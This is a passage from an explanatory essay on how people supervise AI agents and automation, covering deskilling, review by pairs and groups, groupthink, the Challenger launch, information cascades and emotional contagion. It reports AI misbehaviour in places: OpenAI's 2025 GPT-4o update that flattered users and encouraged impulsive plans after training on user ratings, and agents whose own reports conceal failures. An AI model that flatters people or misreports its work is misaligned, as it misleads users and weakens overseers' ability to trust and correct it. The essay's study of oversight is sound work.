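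*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people understand code that an agent has written for them. In the study, 54 computer science students built a tic-tac-toe variant as a web game. Some were randomly assigned an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Everyone then answered questions about their own code without looking at it, and spent up to 20 minutes adding features without the agent.

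The students who used the agent finished the game faster and more accurately, but they understood their code much less well. The gap was more than 0.8 standard deviations, which would put the average agent user below almost four in five of the chatbot users. Yet they were no worse at adding features. Balepur and colleagues explain that the agent had given them better code to build on, which made up for their weaker understanding. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the randomised comparison, because it adjusts for the quality of the first version, which the agent had improved.

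The students with the agent were at no disadvantage when adding new features to sound code. After a failure, however, the code may not be sound, and the supervisor then has a weaker understanding of it without the better starting point. The experiment did not test that situation.

Careful review may help a little. Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, which was still below the chatbot users' average, while those who let changes through automatically answered 62% correctly. However, the groups had only seven and six people, and the first group already knew more about web programming.

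*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar gap in memory. Just after the session, 85% of students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those who had used it. The students without AI had spent nearly twice as long on one task, so the extra time may explain part of the difference.

### Failures without an alarm

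A supervisor can't take over without noticing that something is wrong. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control. An agent might similarly hide a broken database connection by using old data. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an automated aid. During training, the aid was right either 75% or 90% of the time. In some runs, its accuracy then dropped by five or ten percentage points without warning, and participants had to press a button if they thought it had become less reliable. The fitted model implies the following chances that a typical participant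 had pressed the button after 100 screens.

| Drop in accuracy | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

Tan and colleagues emphasise that people were slower to suspect a small decline in the more reliable aid. But people also made far fewer false reports of a decline with that aid, and they were better at telling a real decline from none. This is partly because a five-point drop in reliability increases the errors of a 90% reliable aid by half, but those of a 75% reliable aid by only a fifth.

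Worryingly, people noticed a 50% increase in errors only 55% of the time, even though they knew to look for a decline in performance. Supervisors at work often don't get that instruction. A running count of confirmed errors would help them more than general advice to stay alert.

### Losing skill over months

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become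 cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Zhou (2025) also criticises this omission in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways.

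Later examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original unaided rate, though chance could explain that difference. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, we would expect lower rates both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall.

A Norwegian trial with 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before and 27.2% after, but the data are also consistent with a fall to about 23% or a rise to about 31%. Less experienced doctors showed no reliable change either.

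Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did the unaided examinations. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no decline in unaided detection over three years at a Japanese centre. These results make a large, lasting loss among experienced doctors less likely, but they can't show what would happen to doctors who used AI on every patient for a decade.

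Beginners, by contrast, may never acquire the skills needed to take over. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), programmers learned an unfamiliar software library with or without AI. According to Anthropic, those with AI scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill most needed in a takeover. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

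Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on how people use the AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 people in which AI help reduced later unaided performance by about 0.4 standard deviations, mainly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. It also describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised the unaided test scores of 211 people by 0.27 standard deviations, mainly among those who had it explain concepts. People chose how to use the assistant, so keener learners may account for part of that pattern.

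### When a skill may safely lapse

The World Economic Forum opinion piece *The oversight paradox* proposes asking whether the supervisor "could still do the job without the AI". That test is too strict for some jobs. Few accountants can do long division quickly, but this hardly matters because a spare calculator costs little and is unlikely to break at the same time as the first.

Practice also takes time. Two hours a month adds up to 240 hours over ten years. If the supervisor has to take over once in that period, and lack of practice would add eight hours to the repair, practice takes thirty times as many hours as it saves. In that case, letting the skill lapse and paying a specialist would be cheaper.

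This reasoning does not hold if the safeguard can fail together with the system. A second agent is no use in an outage if it depends on the same provider, and specialists who learned the work before automation eventually retire. A good average record also offers little reassurance if it comes from routine cases and the takeover will happen in an unusual one. The reasoning also fails if the delay could kill someone.

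Supervisors also need their manual skills between emergencies. A programmer who can no longer debug code will be worse at recognising a bad repair by a coding agent, so losing the skill weakens everyday checking as well as the rare takeover. The skills that supervisors need for checking should therefore be the last to lapse.

### Preparing for a handover

Bainbridge recommended a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, where that is impractical, practice on a simulator. Operators can learn how a process behaves on a crude simulator, but they need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Since nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, the training should teach general methods of diagnosis as well as set responses. A programmer who uses a coding agent could similarly repair a real but minor fault without it every two weeks, although no trial has established how often is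 enough.

Employers can't count on people to practise by choice. Some do, and managers at one plant Bainbridge knew had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators switching to manual control. But the students in Balepur's study preferred the agent even though they recognised that they understood less with it. An employer who wants people to practise has to schedule it and accept the lost output.

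A status display for handover should show the system's current state and its intended state. For a coding agent, that means the goal, the last version that passed its tests, every change since then, any commands still running and the repairs that have already failed. The display should draw more on files and test results than on the agent's own summary, because agents' reports sometimes conceal failures. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on this problem in proposing interfaces that help supervisors regain awareness. The display also has to keep working if the agent fails. Bainbridge warned that operators used to computer-generated displays may lose them in an emergency, and mentioned a suggestion to use directly wired displays for the main readings.

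The time available determines what a person can usefully do. The table adapts Bainbridge's advice to AI agents.

| Time before serious harm | Who should respond | With an AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seconds | The system, automatically | A spending limit blocks a run of wrong payments |
| Enough to act but not to diagnose | A person, with a few rehearsed steps that buy time | An engineer cuts off the agent's access, then investigates |
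| Several minutes or more | A person, after working out what has happened | A programmer reads the changes before repairing them |

A driver who looks up a second before impact, as the Uber operator did, belongs in the top row. Bainbridge argued that for failures this fast, nobody should build the system if no automatic response is reliable enough and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

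Much of the time pressure disappears if the system can enter a safe state while the person catches up. Where stopping is simple and causes little disruption, the system should stop by itself. An aircraft in flight can't stop, and pausing can cause harm in other systems. For example, an agent that halts halfway through converting a database may leave half of the records in a format that other programs can't read. The designer therefore has to decide in advance where the agent may stop and how it will return to the last such point. The team should test stopping and recovery on an ordinary day, because an untested stop button may not work.

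### Signs before an emergency

To check whether a supervisor has lost situation awareness, a colleague can interrupt their ordinary work, cover the screen, and ask what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next, then compare the answers with the log. A programmer who has to ask the agent to explain a change made that morning is not ready to take over. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported that with AI they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do and less often stepped through it with a debugger.

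Loss of skill is harder to see, because the assisted work still looks good. In Balepur's experiment, students who knew more about web programming did better on the first task only if they had the chatbot; with the agent, novices did as well as experts. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) argues that two programmers can produce the same work with AI even if they differ in skill, and studies whether tests without AI can tell them apart. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's results on logic puzzles with AI help overstated what they could do once it was gone.

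An organisation therefore has to test people without the AI, ideally starting before it introduces the system, and on enough cases. If a doctor whose skill has not changed does 100 unaided colonoscopies before the introduction and 100 after, chance alone will shift the detection rate by six points or more about a third of the time. A decline as large as the Polish one would be hard to distinguish from chance in any single doctor, so the organisation would have to pool results from many doctors or follow each one for longer.

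## Reviewing in pairs and deciding in groups

An organisation that doubts whether one supervisor will catch enough faults can add a second. For example, it might have two engineers approve each change from a coding agent. Uber had two people in each test car until a few months before its fatal crash. The idea comes from engineering, where duplication works well. If a pump fails one time in ten, two pumps will both fail only one time in a hundred, provided that their failures are unrelated. Two people's failures are seldom unrelated, because each person knows about the other.

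### The second reviewer

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) compared people who checked an automated system alone with people who believed they shared the job. The 36 participants, nearly all students, spent 48 minutes running a simulated chemical plant, where they ordered chemicals, changed coolant and supervised a system that made 144 diagnoses, such as "temperature high". To verify a diagnosis, they had to open two readings. The experimenters told one group that a partner at the next desk would check the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count. Because the automation never made an error, the experiment could measure how much people checked but not how many faults they would catch.

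| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person working alone | 112 | 78% |
| One person with a partner | 85 | 59% |
| Both partners combined | 125 | 87% |
| Two independent people at the solo rate (calculated) | 137 | 95% |

The last row shows how much a second person could have added. A person working alone skipped 22% of the diagnoses. If two such people chose independently which diagnoses to check, they would both skip the same diagnosis about 5% of the time (22% of 22%), so together they would cover 137. The real pairs covered 125, achieving about half of the possible gain. They did 50% more checking than one person and covered 11% more diagnoses.

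The pairs' lead over people working alone could be due to chance, but there were only about nine pairs, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. The pairs were clearly ahead for about the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone checked slightly more and people with partners slightly less, until the lead had almost gone. A short trial may therefore make paired review look more effective than it will be in daily use.

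Psychologists call this drop in effort social loafing. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments, in which the automation did sometimes fail. People with a partner found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. Another group worked in pairs but expected feedback on their individual performance afterwards. They checked the automation and detected failures about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person. The feedback was to come only after the experiment, so they can't have learned from it while they worked, and expecting it was enough to improve their performance.

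A second reviewer can still help even if working in a pair makes each person catch 25% fewer faults. Suppose a reviewer catches 50% of faults alone and 37.5% with a partner. If the two miss faults independently, together they will catch 61%, which is more than one person working alone but less than the 75% that two fully diligent reviewers would catch. With the same 25% loss, if a lone reviewer would catch more than about 89% of faults, two reviewers who rely on each other do worse than one careful person.

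Even diligent reviewers may miss the same faults. Suppose half of an agent's faults are obvious and half are subtle, and any reviewer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. One reviewer catches 50% overall. Two reviewers, both working diligently, catch 99% of the obvious faults and 19% of the subtle ones, or 59% overall. A second reviewer with different expertise or evidence would add more than one with the same expertise and evidence as the first. Shared weaknesses may also help explain another result that Cymek and colleagues cite. Skitka's group found that two-person crews made about as many omission and commission errors with an automated aid as individuals did.

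In many workplaces the second reviewer sees the work only after the first has passed it. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes an experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022) on such double checks of chemical products. People who learned that the first checker made almost no errors checked less and less often. They then missed more of the defects that the first checker had overlooked than people who did the whole check alone.

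The second checker may have good reason to relax. If one item in 100 is faulty and the first checker misses one fault in 100, the second will find, on average, one missed fault in every 10,000 items. If an employer pays for a second check because that one fault could be disastrous, the employer also has to give the checker a reason to care about finding it.

The first checker can also be a machine. In the main experiment of *Lean back or lean in?*, 42 students looked for defects in images of circuit boards. Some believed that a robot arm had already inspected the boards, and they saw the defects it had marked. The robot marked every defect in the first 240 images but missed five in the last 80. People working with the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. Yet both groups uncovered nearly all of each image, spent about the same time on it, and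 reported trying hard. The researchers concluded that people working with the robot had looked without taking in what they saw.

Social loafing is only one possible explanation. People with the robot had gone through 240 images without finding an unmarked defect, and the earlier search experiments showed that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Whatever the cause, the result is a warning to managers who judge reviewers by time spent or pages opened, because the groups did not differ on these measures.

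In research summarised in the same paper, Karau and Williams found that people are more likely to loaf when nobody can identify their individual contributions, when the task seems unimportant, when their partner performs well and when both people do the same thing. A second approval on an agent's routine code change can easily meet all four conditions. A manager can look for reviewers who almost never object once a colleague has approved, but this is only a hint of loafing, because the first reviewer may already have caught most of the faults.

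### Groupthink

Unlike the partners in these experiments, the members of a team deciding whether to release a system talk to each other. They can correct one another's mistakes, but they can also talk one another out of well-founded doubts. The best-known theory of how this happens is groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis proposed in 1971. He suggested that close-knit groups can want agreement so badly that they stop examining the alternatives. *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) presents the theory as a chain from conditions to symptoms to a defective decision.

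| Part of the theory | What Janis described |
| --- | --- |
| Conditions | A cohesive group; isolation from outsiders; a leader who favours one option; no methodical procedure; members with similar backgrounds and views; stress from a threat, a recent failure or a very hard choice |
| Symptoms | A feeling of invulnerability; explaining away warnings; certainty of the group's own morality; stereotypes of opponents; pressure on dissenters; self-censorship; an illusion that everyone agrees; "mindguards" who shield the group from unwelcome information |
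| Defects in the decision | Few alternatives considered; little use of experts; no attention to new risks of the chosen option or to the benefits of rejected ones; no plan for failure |

Janis thought cohesion was necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. He had groups under severe stress in mind, and he wanted to see practically all the symptoms, along with the conditions that lead to groupthink and the resulting defects in decision-making, before calling a case groupthink. Many people now apply the word to any group decision that turned out badly. Used that way, it can't explain why a decision failed, because every failure counts as an example.

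Janis based his conclusions on case histories, comparing American policy failures, such as the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba, with successes, such as the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews later attempts to test those conclusions. In the most rigorous, Tetlock and colleagues (1992) coded how historians and other writers had described ten decision-making groups. Their results matched Janis's verdict on all seven of his own cases. Faults in a group's structure and procedures were closely linked to its drive for agreement, but cohesion and a stressful situation were not. However, the writers already knew which decisions had failed, and this may have influenced how they described the groups.

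### The Challenger launch

Many accounts of groupthink use the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as an example. It broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned NASA that cold might stop the rubber seals in the rockets' joints from working. They advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. The forecast for the launch was about 26°F (−3°C).

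The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described what followed in its 1986 report. A NASA manager said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, and Thiokol's staff left the call to confer among themselves. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, using a sketch of the joint and photographs of soot that had leaked past the seals on earlier flights. A senior manager then asked the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers reversed the recommendation without polling the engineers.

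Some of this fits Janis's description, particularly the pressure on people who disagreed. Esser and a colleague found 88 statements in the report that bore on groupthink, and twice as many pointed towards it as against it. But the report was written to explain a flawed decision, so that majority is not surprising. Boisjoly and Thompson also spoke openly instead of censoring themselves, and no one in the room could have believed that everyone agreed.

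The testimony points to two other faults. The contractor normally had to prove that it was safe to fly, but the head of engineering said that his team found itself trying to prove that night that the rocket would fail, and could not. The objections also never reached the officials with the final say. The Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that these officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

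In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), the sociologist Diane Vaughan recalls searching NASA's records for misconduct and finding that decisions the Commission had called rule violations followed NASA's own rules. She concluded that the Challenger launch was a mistake, not a calculated gamble. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of her book, describes a culture in which people explained away unwelcome test results, a habit Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance.

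Each explanation suggests a different remedy. A team with groupthink needs more dissent, but Thiokol already had dissent. It needed a rule about who had the burden of proof, and a way for an objection to reach the person with the authority to stop the launch. If Vaughan is right, NASA also needed someone to ask, long before that evening, why it had come to accept damaged seals. A team that has seen an agent make the same small unauthorised change fifty times could ask why it has come to accept that change.

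### Experiments on groupthink

Experiments avoid the problem of hindsight because researchers can create a condition that Janis described in some groups and not in others. The 11 laboratory studies Esser reviews give little or no support to the idea that cohesion causes groupthink. In several, cohesive groups censored themselves less than other groups, contrary to the theory.

The results on leadership are more consistent. In a study by Leana (1985), groups with a directive leader discussed fewer solutions and tended to adopt the one the leader had announced early, although their members privately agreed with it less. Flowers (1977) and Richardson (1994) found that groups with directive leaders brought up fewer facts. Some evidence suggests that procedure matters too. In one study, cohesive groups disagreed least when their instructions limited debate.

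In the largest test of the groupthink model, an experiment that Aldag describes, Park (2000) examined 23 of its predictions. Two received significant support, while seven significant results contradicted the predictions. At the usual threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 23 tests, so two successes are weak support.

Aldag, a critic of the theory for three decades, considers it virtually without support. Esser thought in 1998 that it was too early to judge, because researchers had tested so few parts of it properly. Rose made a similar complaint in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (2011). Supporters can also fairly argue that students discussing an invented problem don't feel the stress that Janis had in mind, but this leaves the theory dependent on case histories.

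The evidence gives someone who runs a review team some reason to worry about a manager who announces the answer at the start of the meeting, but no reason to break up a group of friends.

### Conformity

Groups can reach bad decisions in simpler ways that researchers have tested more thoroughly, such as conformity. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people were asked which of three lines matched another in length, after several of the experimenter's assistants had all given the same wrong answer. The task was easy, yet people went along with the majority about a third of the time.

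People who conform to a group may say what it says without believing it, or they may come to believe it. McCauley (1989) re-examined Janis's cases and, by Esser's account, found mere compliance in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions but real acceptance in four other cases. A secret ballot can bring out the doubts of people who have only complied, but it doesn't help with people whom the group has convinced. It can also end pluralistic ignorance, in which each person who disagrees keeps quiet because they think they are the only one.

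### Information that only one person has

Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Suppose three engineers are deciding whether to release an agent. They all know the same three reasons for release and the same one reason against, and each also knows one reason against that the others don't. Each engineer therefore sees three reasons for release and two against. If the reasons carry equal weight, all three favour release, although together they know of four reasons against.

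*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) studied whether discussion brings out what individuals know. Groups had to choose a candidate for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. Collins's *Group deliberation* recounts that groups rarely did so when that candidate's advantages were scattered among the members, an arrangement psychologists call a hidden profile.

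Part of the reason is arithmetic and would hold even if nobody were timid or biased. If each of the three engineers has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to only one of them comes up 30% of the time. A fact known to all three comes up 66% of the time, because it goes unmentioned only if all three leave it out (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34%).

People also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, according to *Information sampling in group decision making*. An engineer who favours release would therefore have even less reason to mention a problem that nobody else knows about. *Shared Information Bias* reports that groups rely more on shared facts when they are short of time or when their task is a matter of judgement with no provably correct answer. Both conditions apply to a release meeting held the day before launch.

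More discussion helps only if it brings out new facts. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about facts all three members already knew, but only the amount of discussion about facts that not all of them knew affected the quality of their decisions.

### Information cascades

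People who give their verdicts in turn can go wrong even if they aren't trying to please anyone. Suppose that reviewers judge whether an agent's change is sound, that sound and faulty changes are equally common, and that each reviewer's own reading is right 70% of the time. The first two reviewers read the change as sound and say so. The third reads it as faulty, but knows that two equally reliable readings point the other way, and so sensibly says "sound". The fourth learns nothing from that answer, because the third would have given it anyway, and so faces the same choice. From then on, everyone repeats the first two verdicts, a pattern economists call an information cascade.

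The table compares this with reviewers who write down their verdicts before hearing anyone else's. In the version where reviewers speak in turn, a reviewer follows their own reading if it and the earlier verdicts are evenly balanced.

| | Verdicts spoken in turn | Verdicts written privately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority of 5 is right | 82% | 84% |
| Majority of 21 is right | 84% | 97% |
| 5 reviewers are unanimous | 58% | 17% |
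| A unanimous "sound" from 5 reviewers is wrong | 16% | 1.4% |

With five reviewers, a cascade barely reduces accuracy. The greater danger is that it makes unanimity look like strong evidence. A manager who sees five approvals may think the risk of a fault is about 1% when it is about 16%, because only the first two reviewers contributed any information and the rest repeated what they heard. Adding more reviewers won't help, because they will also repeat what they heard.

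The example leaves a lot out. Real reviewers can explain their reasons, which tells the next person far more than the word "sound" alone. Judgements made in sequence can also be very accurate, as *Minimizing social bias with sequential collaboration* (2025) notes of online projects in which contributors adjust one another's numerical entries. An adjustment carries more information than a yes or a no. Cascades are most likely when the next reviewer sees only a tick in a box, which is how many code-approval systems display a colleague's verdict.

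### The over-flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the update had passed the company's checks.

The update did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which OpenAI compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Some of the expert staff who try out each model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not explicitly identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were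 reason enough to hold back an update with good results. It chose to release the update and later called this "the wrong call".

This resembles groupthink in that a team went ahead despite a warning, but the account contains little else from Janis's list. It mentions no leader who pressed for release, no pressure on the testers and no one who kept the testers' doubts from the decision-makers. The decision-makers knew about the testers' unease and considered it, but gave it too little weight.

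Trust in a metric explains these facts better. Willison (2025) thinks the company's biggest failure was letting the results of automated tests and A/B tests override the testers' judgment. The choice is easier to understand from the company's position. Interconnects points out that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with an odd model, and that relying on impressions feels risky when the other scores are good. Boisjoly had the same difficulty in 1986, when NASA asked him to put a number on his concern about the seals and he said he couldn't.

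The metric was also weaker evidence than it appeared. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes may have helped make the model more agreeable. The A/B test also used those ratings, so it was not an independent check on this fault. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings will produce a flattering model, and that model will score well on a test based on their ratings. The testers' impressions were more independent, which was a reason to give them more weight.

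This verdict depends on the company's own account, published a week after the update's release. The account leaves out who took part in the decision, whether anyone argued for delay and whether commercial pressure influenced the outcome. Groupthink would be more plausible if minutes or interviews showed that people held back objections.

Hindsight also makes the testers' warning look clearer than it was. OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that then caused no trouble. If they feel that way about half of all updates, blocking all of those would delay many releases and usually prevent no harm. A less disruptive rule is to turn the unease into a question that someone can test before release. A tester who finds a model "off" could spend an afternoon describing reckless plans to it and counting how often it praises them. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for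 sycophancy and to block releases on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good.

### Private judgements before discussion

The simplest protection against a cascade is to have everyone write down a verdict before anyone speaks, so that people can't copy each other's answers. For a single decision, this takes a few minutes. But written verdicts alone would not help the three engineers with the hidden profile, who would all vote for release. They also need to write down the facts behind their verdicts, including any that colleagues may not know. The chair can then go through those facts before discussing the verdicts.

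Some evidence supports the second step. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* cites a 2004 review by Wittenbaum and colleagues, which reported that people who try to recall relevant information before a meeting are more likely to mention facts that only they know. This supports making notes in advance, but it does not show how many more faults a review team would catch.

### Named responsibility

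The best direct evidence on supervising automation supports making individual performance visible. In Cymek's experiments, pairs regained their advantage when each member expected personal feedback. A signature on an approval form may not have the same effect if nobody finds out whether the signatory looked. Feedback also requires someone to know which faults the reviewer missed, and ordinary records seldom show this.

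A team can also give two reviewers different things to look for. One might examine what the agent did with customer data, and the other whether its tests could reveal a failure. Neither can then assume that the other has checked the same things, and each brings different knowledge. But only one person looks for each kind of fault, so the arrangement suits work that one reviewer couldn't check well alone.

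Accountability also changes how groups decide. Esser describes experiments by Kroon and colleagues in which some groups expected to answer for their decisions. In the first, the accountable groups found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly and chose less risky options, especially if members were individually accountable. A second experiment produced similar effects in groups of men but not in groups of women. Kroon's team also predicted that accountability would not help groups whose problem is excessive optimism. Nobody has shown this, but it is worth bearing in mind for a team excited about its new product.

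### The leader and the outside reader

Janis advised leaders to stay impartial, though he cautioned, according to the Yale Alumni Magazine, that his remedies were hypothetical. Experiments on directive leaders have since given this advice more support than most of his others. They compared whole styles of leadership, so they don't isolate the effect of speaking last. Still, the groups in Leana's study followed leaders who had stated their preference early, and waiting removes that cue and has no downside. Waiting doesn't work if the team already knows what the leader wants, for example because the leader has promised customers a release date.

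An outside reader is someone with no part in the project who examines the evidence before the decision. The case for using one rests mainly on reasoning rather than experiments. An outsider is likely to know things the team doesn't, and hasn't spent months getting used to the system's oddities. In the only laboratory study of isolated groups in Esser's review (Moorhead and Montanari, 1986), isolated groups considered fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions, but they also consulted experts more often, which contradicts groupthink theory.

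The outsider should see the raw evidence before the team's conclusion. Someone who first reads a summary headed "ready for release" starts from the same answer as the team. Reading an agent's logs without the summary takes longer, so a team might reserve this for releases that would be hard to reverse.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option in a meeting. This guarantees that someone will object, and it protects the objector, who is only doing a job. But colleagues can discount the objections for the same reason. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that a group member who really disagreed stimulated more and better ideas than one who played devil's advocate.

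Other findings also favour inviting someone who already has doubts to speak over appointing a devil's advocate. Groups whose members disagree are more likely to bring out unshared information, according to the review by Wittenbaum and colleagues. In some of Asch's experiments, people went along with the majority far less often when one of his assistants gave the right answer. Verdicts written privately before the meeting show who has doubts. If everyone favours the same option, a devil's advocate is a reasonable substitute.

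Dissent doesn't help if the group can ignore it. Boisjoly and Thompson were sincere, well informed and persistent, but the launch still went ahead. A review team could require a written answer to each serious objection, and send both the objection and the answer to whoever makes the final decision. At Thiokol, this requirement would have sent the engineers' warning to the officials who never heard it. It would also delay some sound releases.

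## Emotions that spread to the supervisor

People who work together pass on feelings as well as opinions. An engineer who walks into a tense room may grow tense before anyone has explained the problem. Psychologists call this emotional contagion, which means taking on a mood or feeling that another person expresses. It differs from conformity and groupthink because nobody has to state a view first. A supervisor can also develop feelings about the machine.

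Hatfield, Cacioppo and Rapson (1994), in *Mechanisms of emotional contagion*, describe contagion as a family of phenomena with several causes. In the best-known mechanism, people automatically copy the expressions, postures and tones of voice around them, and feedback from their own muscles then produces some of the matching feeling. Someone who returns a smile, for example, becomes slightly more cheerful. Other researchers proposed a second, more deliberate mechanism, in which a person who is unsure how to feel looks at others and treats their feelings as information about the situation.

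### Mood in a group

In the classic group experiment, reported in *The Ripple Effect* (Barsade, 2002), 94 business students in 29 small groups played managers dividing a pot of bonus money. If a group didn't agree within 30 minutes, no employee would get a bonus. One member of each group was secretly a drama student, who always spoke first and gave the same speech, varying only his manner, which was cheerful, calmly warm, hostile or listless.

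Students' moods moved towards the actor's. On a nine-point scale, mood rose by 0.41 points with a pleasant actor and fell by 0.26 with an unpleasant one. The gap is about 0.6 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Observers who watched videos of the students without knowing the study's purpose saw a similar difference. Unpleasant and energetic moods did not spread more strongly than others, though Barsade had expected them to.

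The evidence that mood changed how the groups worked is weaker. Groups in a better mood cooperated more (a correlation of 0.44) and had less conflict (−0.42), but the observers' ratings of cooperation and conflict were almost exact opposites, so this is closer to one finding than two. With 26 groups in that analysis, the true correlation with cooperation could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.71. These correlations also use the mood each group ended up in, which may itself have resulted from getting on well. The actor's assigned manner was almost unrelated to how cooperative the students rated themselves or one another.

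Mood can spread through text too, but the best-known demonstration found a tiny effect. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) altered what 689,003 Facebook users saw for a week by hiding some of their friends' positive or negative posts. When users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. This effect, 0.02 standard deviations, was so small that only a very large sample could detect it. But the intervention was also mild, since users still saw plenty of other posts. An anxious message from a colleague during an incident could have a much larger effect.

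The study is now better known for a dispute over consent. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, the two main objections are that users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms and that the study had no meaningful outside ethical review. The journal's editor, Verma, published an expression of concern that users may not have had a proper chance to give informed consent or opt out. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the US federal rules on research with human subjects.

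### Calm and alarm during an incident

Calm colleagues could make a warning seem unimportant to a supervisor. Alarmed colleagues could narrow the supervisor's attention to one screen or prompt a needless shutdown. These effects are inferences, because neither Barsade's students nor the Facebook users had a warning to judge. The field studies that Barsade cites found that moods converged among nurses, accountants and professional cricketers. This is evidence that moods spread at work, but it does not show how they affect a control room's or incident team's ability to detect problems.

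We can use signal detection theory to estimate how a room's mood might affect a reviewer. The reviewer in the first section caught 50% of harmful actions and flagged about ten actions a day, with a criterion (c) of about 1.2. If a calm room raised the criterion by 0.3, a figure invented for illustration, the catch rate would fall to 38% and the reviewer would flag about five actions a day. If alarm lowered it by the same amount, the catch rate would rise to 62%, but the reviewer would flag about 22 actions a day. Alarm that also narrowed attention would lower sensitivity (d′), so the reviewer would catch fewer harmful actions for the same number of flags.

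A supervisor can reasonably take cues from colleagues' faces if those colleagues have looked at the evidence. If they are calm only because everyone else is, their calm adds no information, just as repeated verdicts add none in an information cascade. The supervisor can find out which is the case by asking, "What have you checked?" Even the person in charge has reason to ask. Barsade cites an experiment with pairs in which the more powerful person caught the other's mood more readily than the less powerful person did.

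### The robot that pleaded

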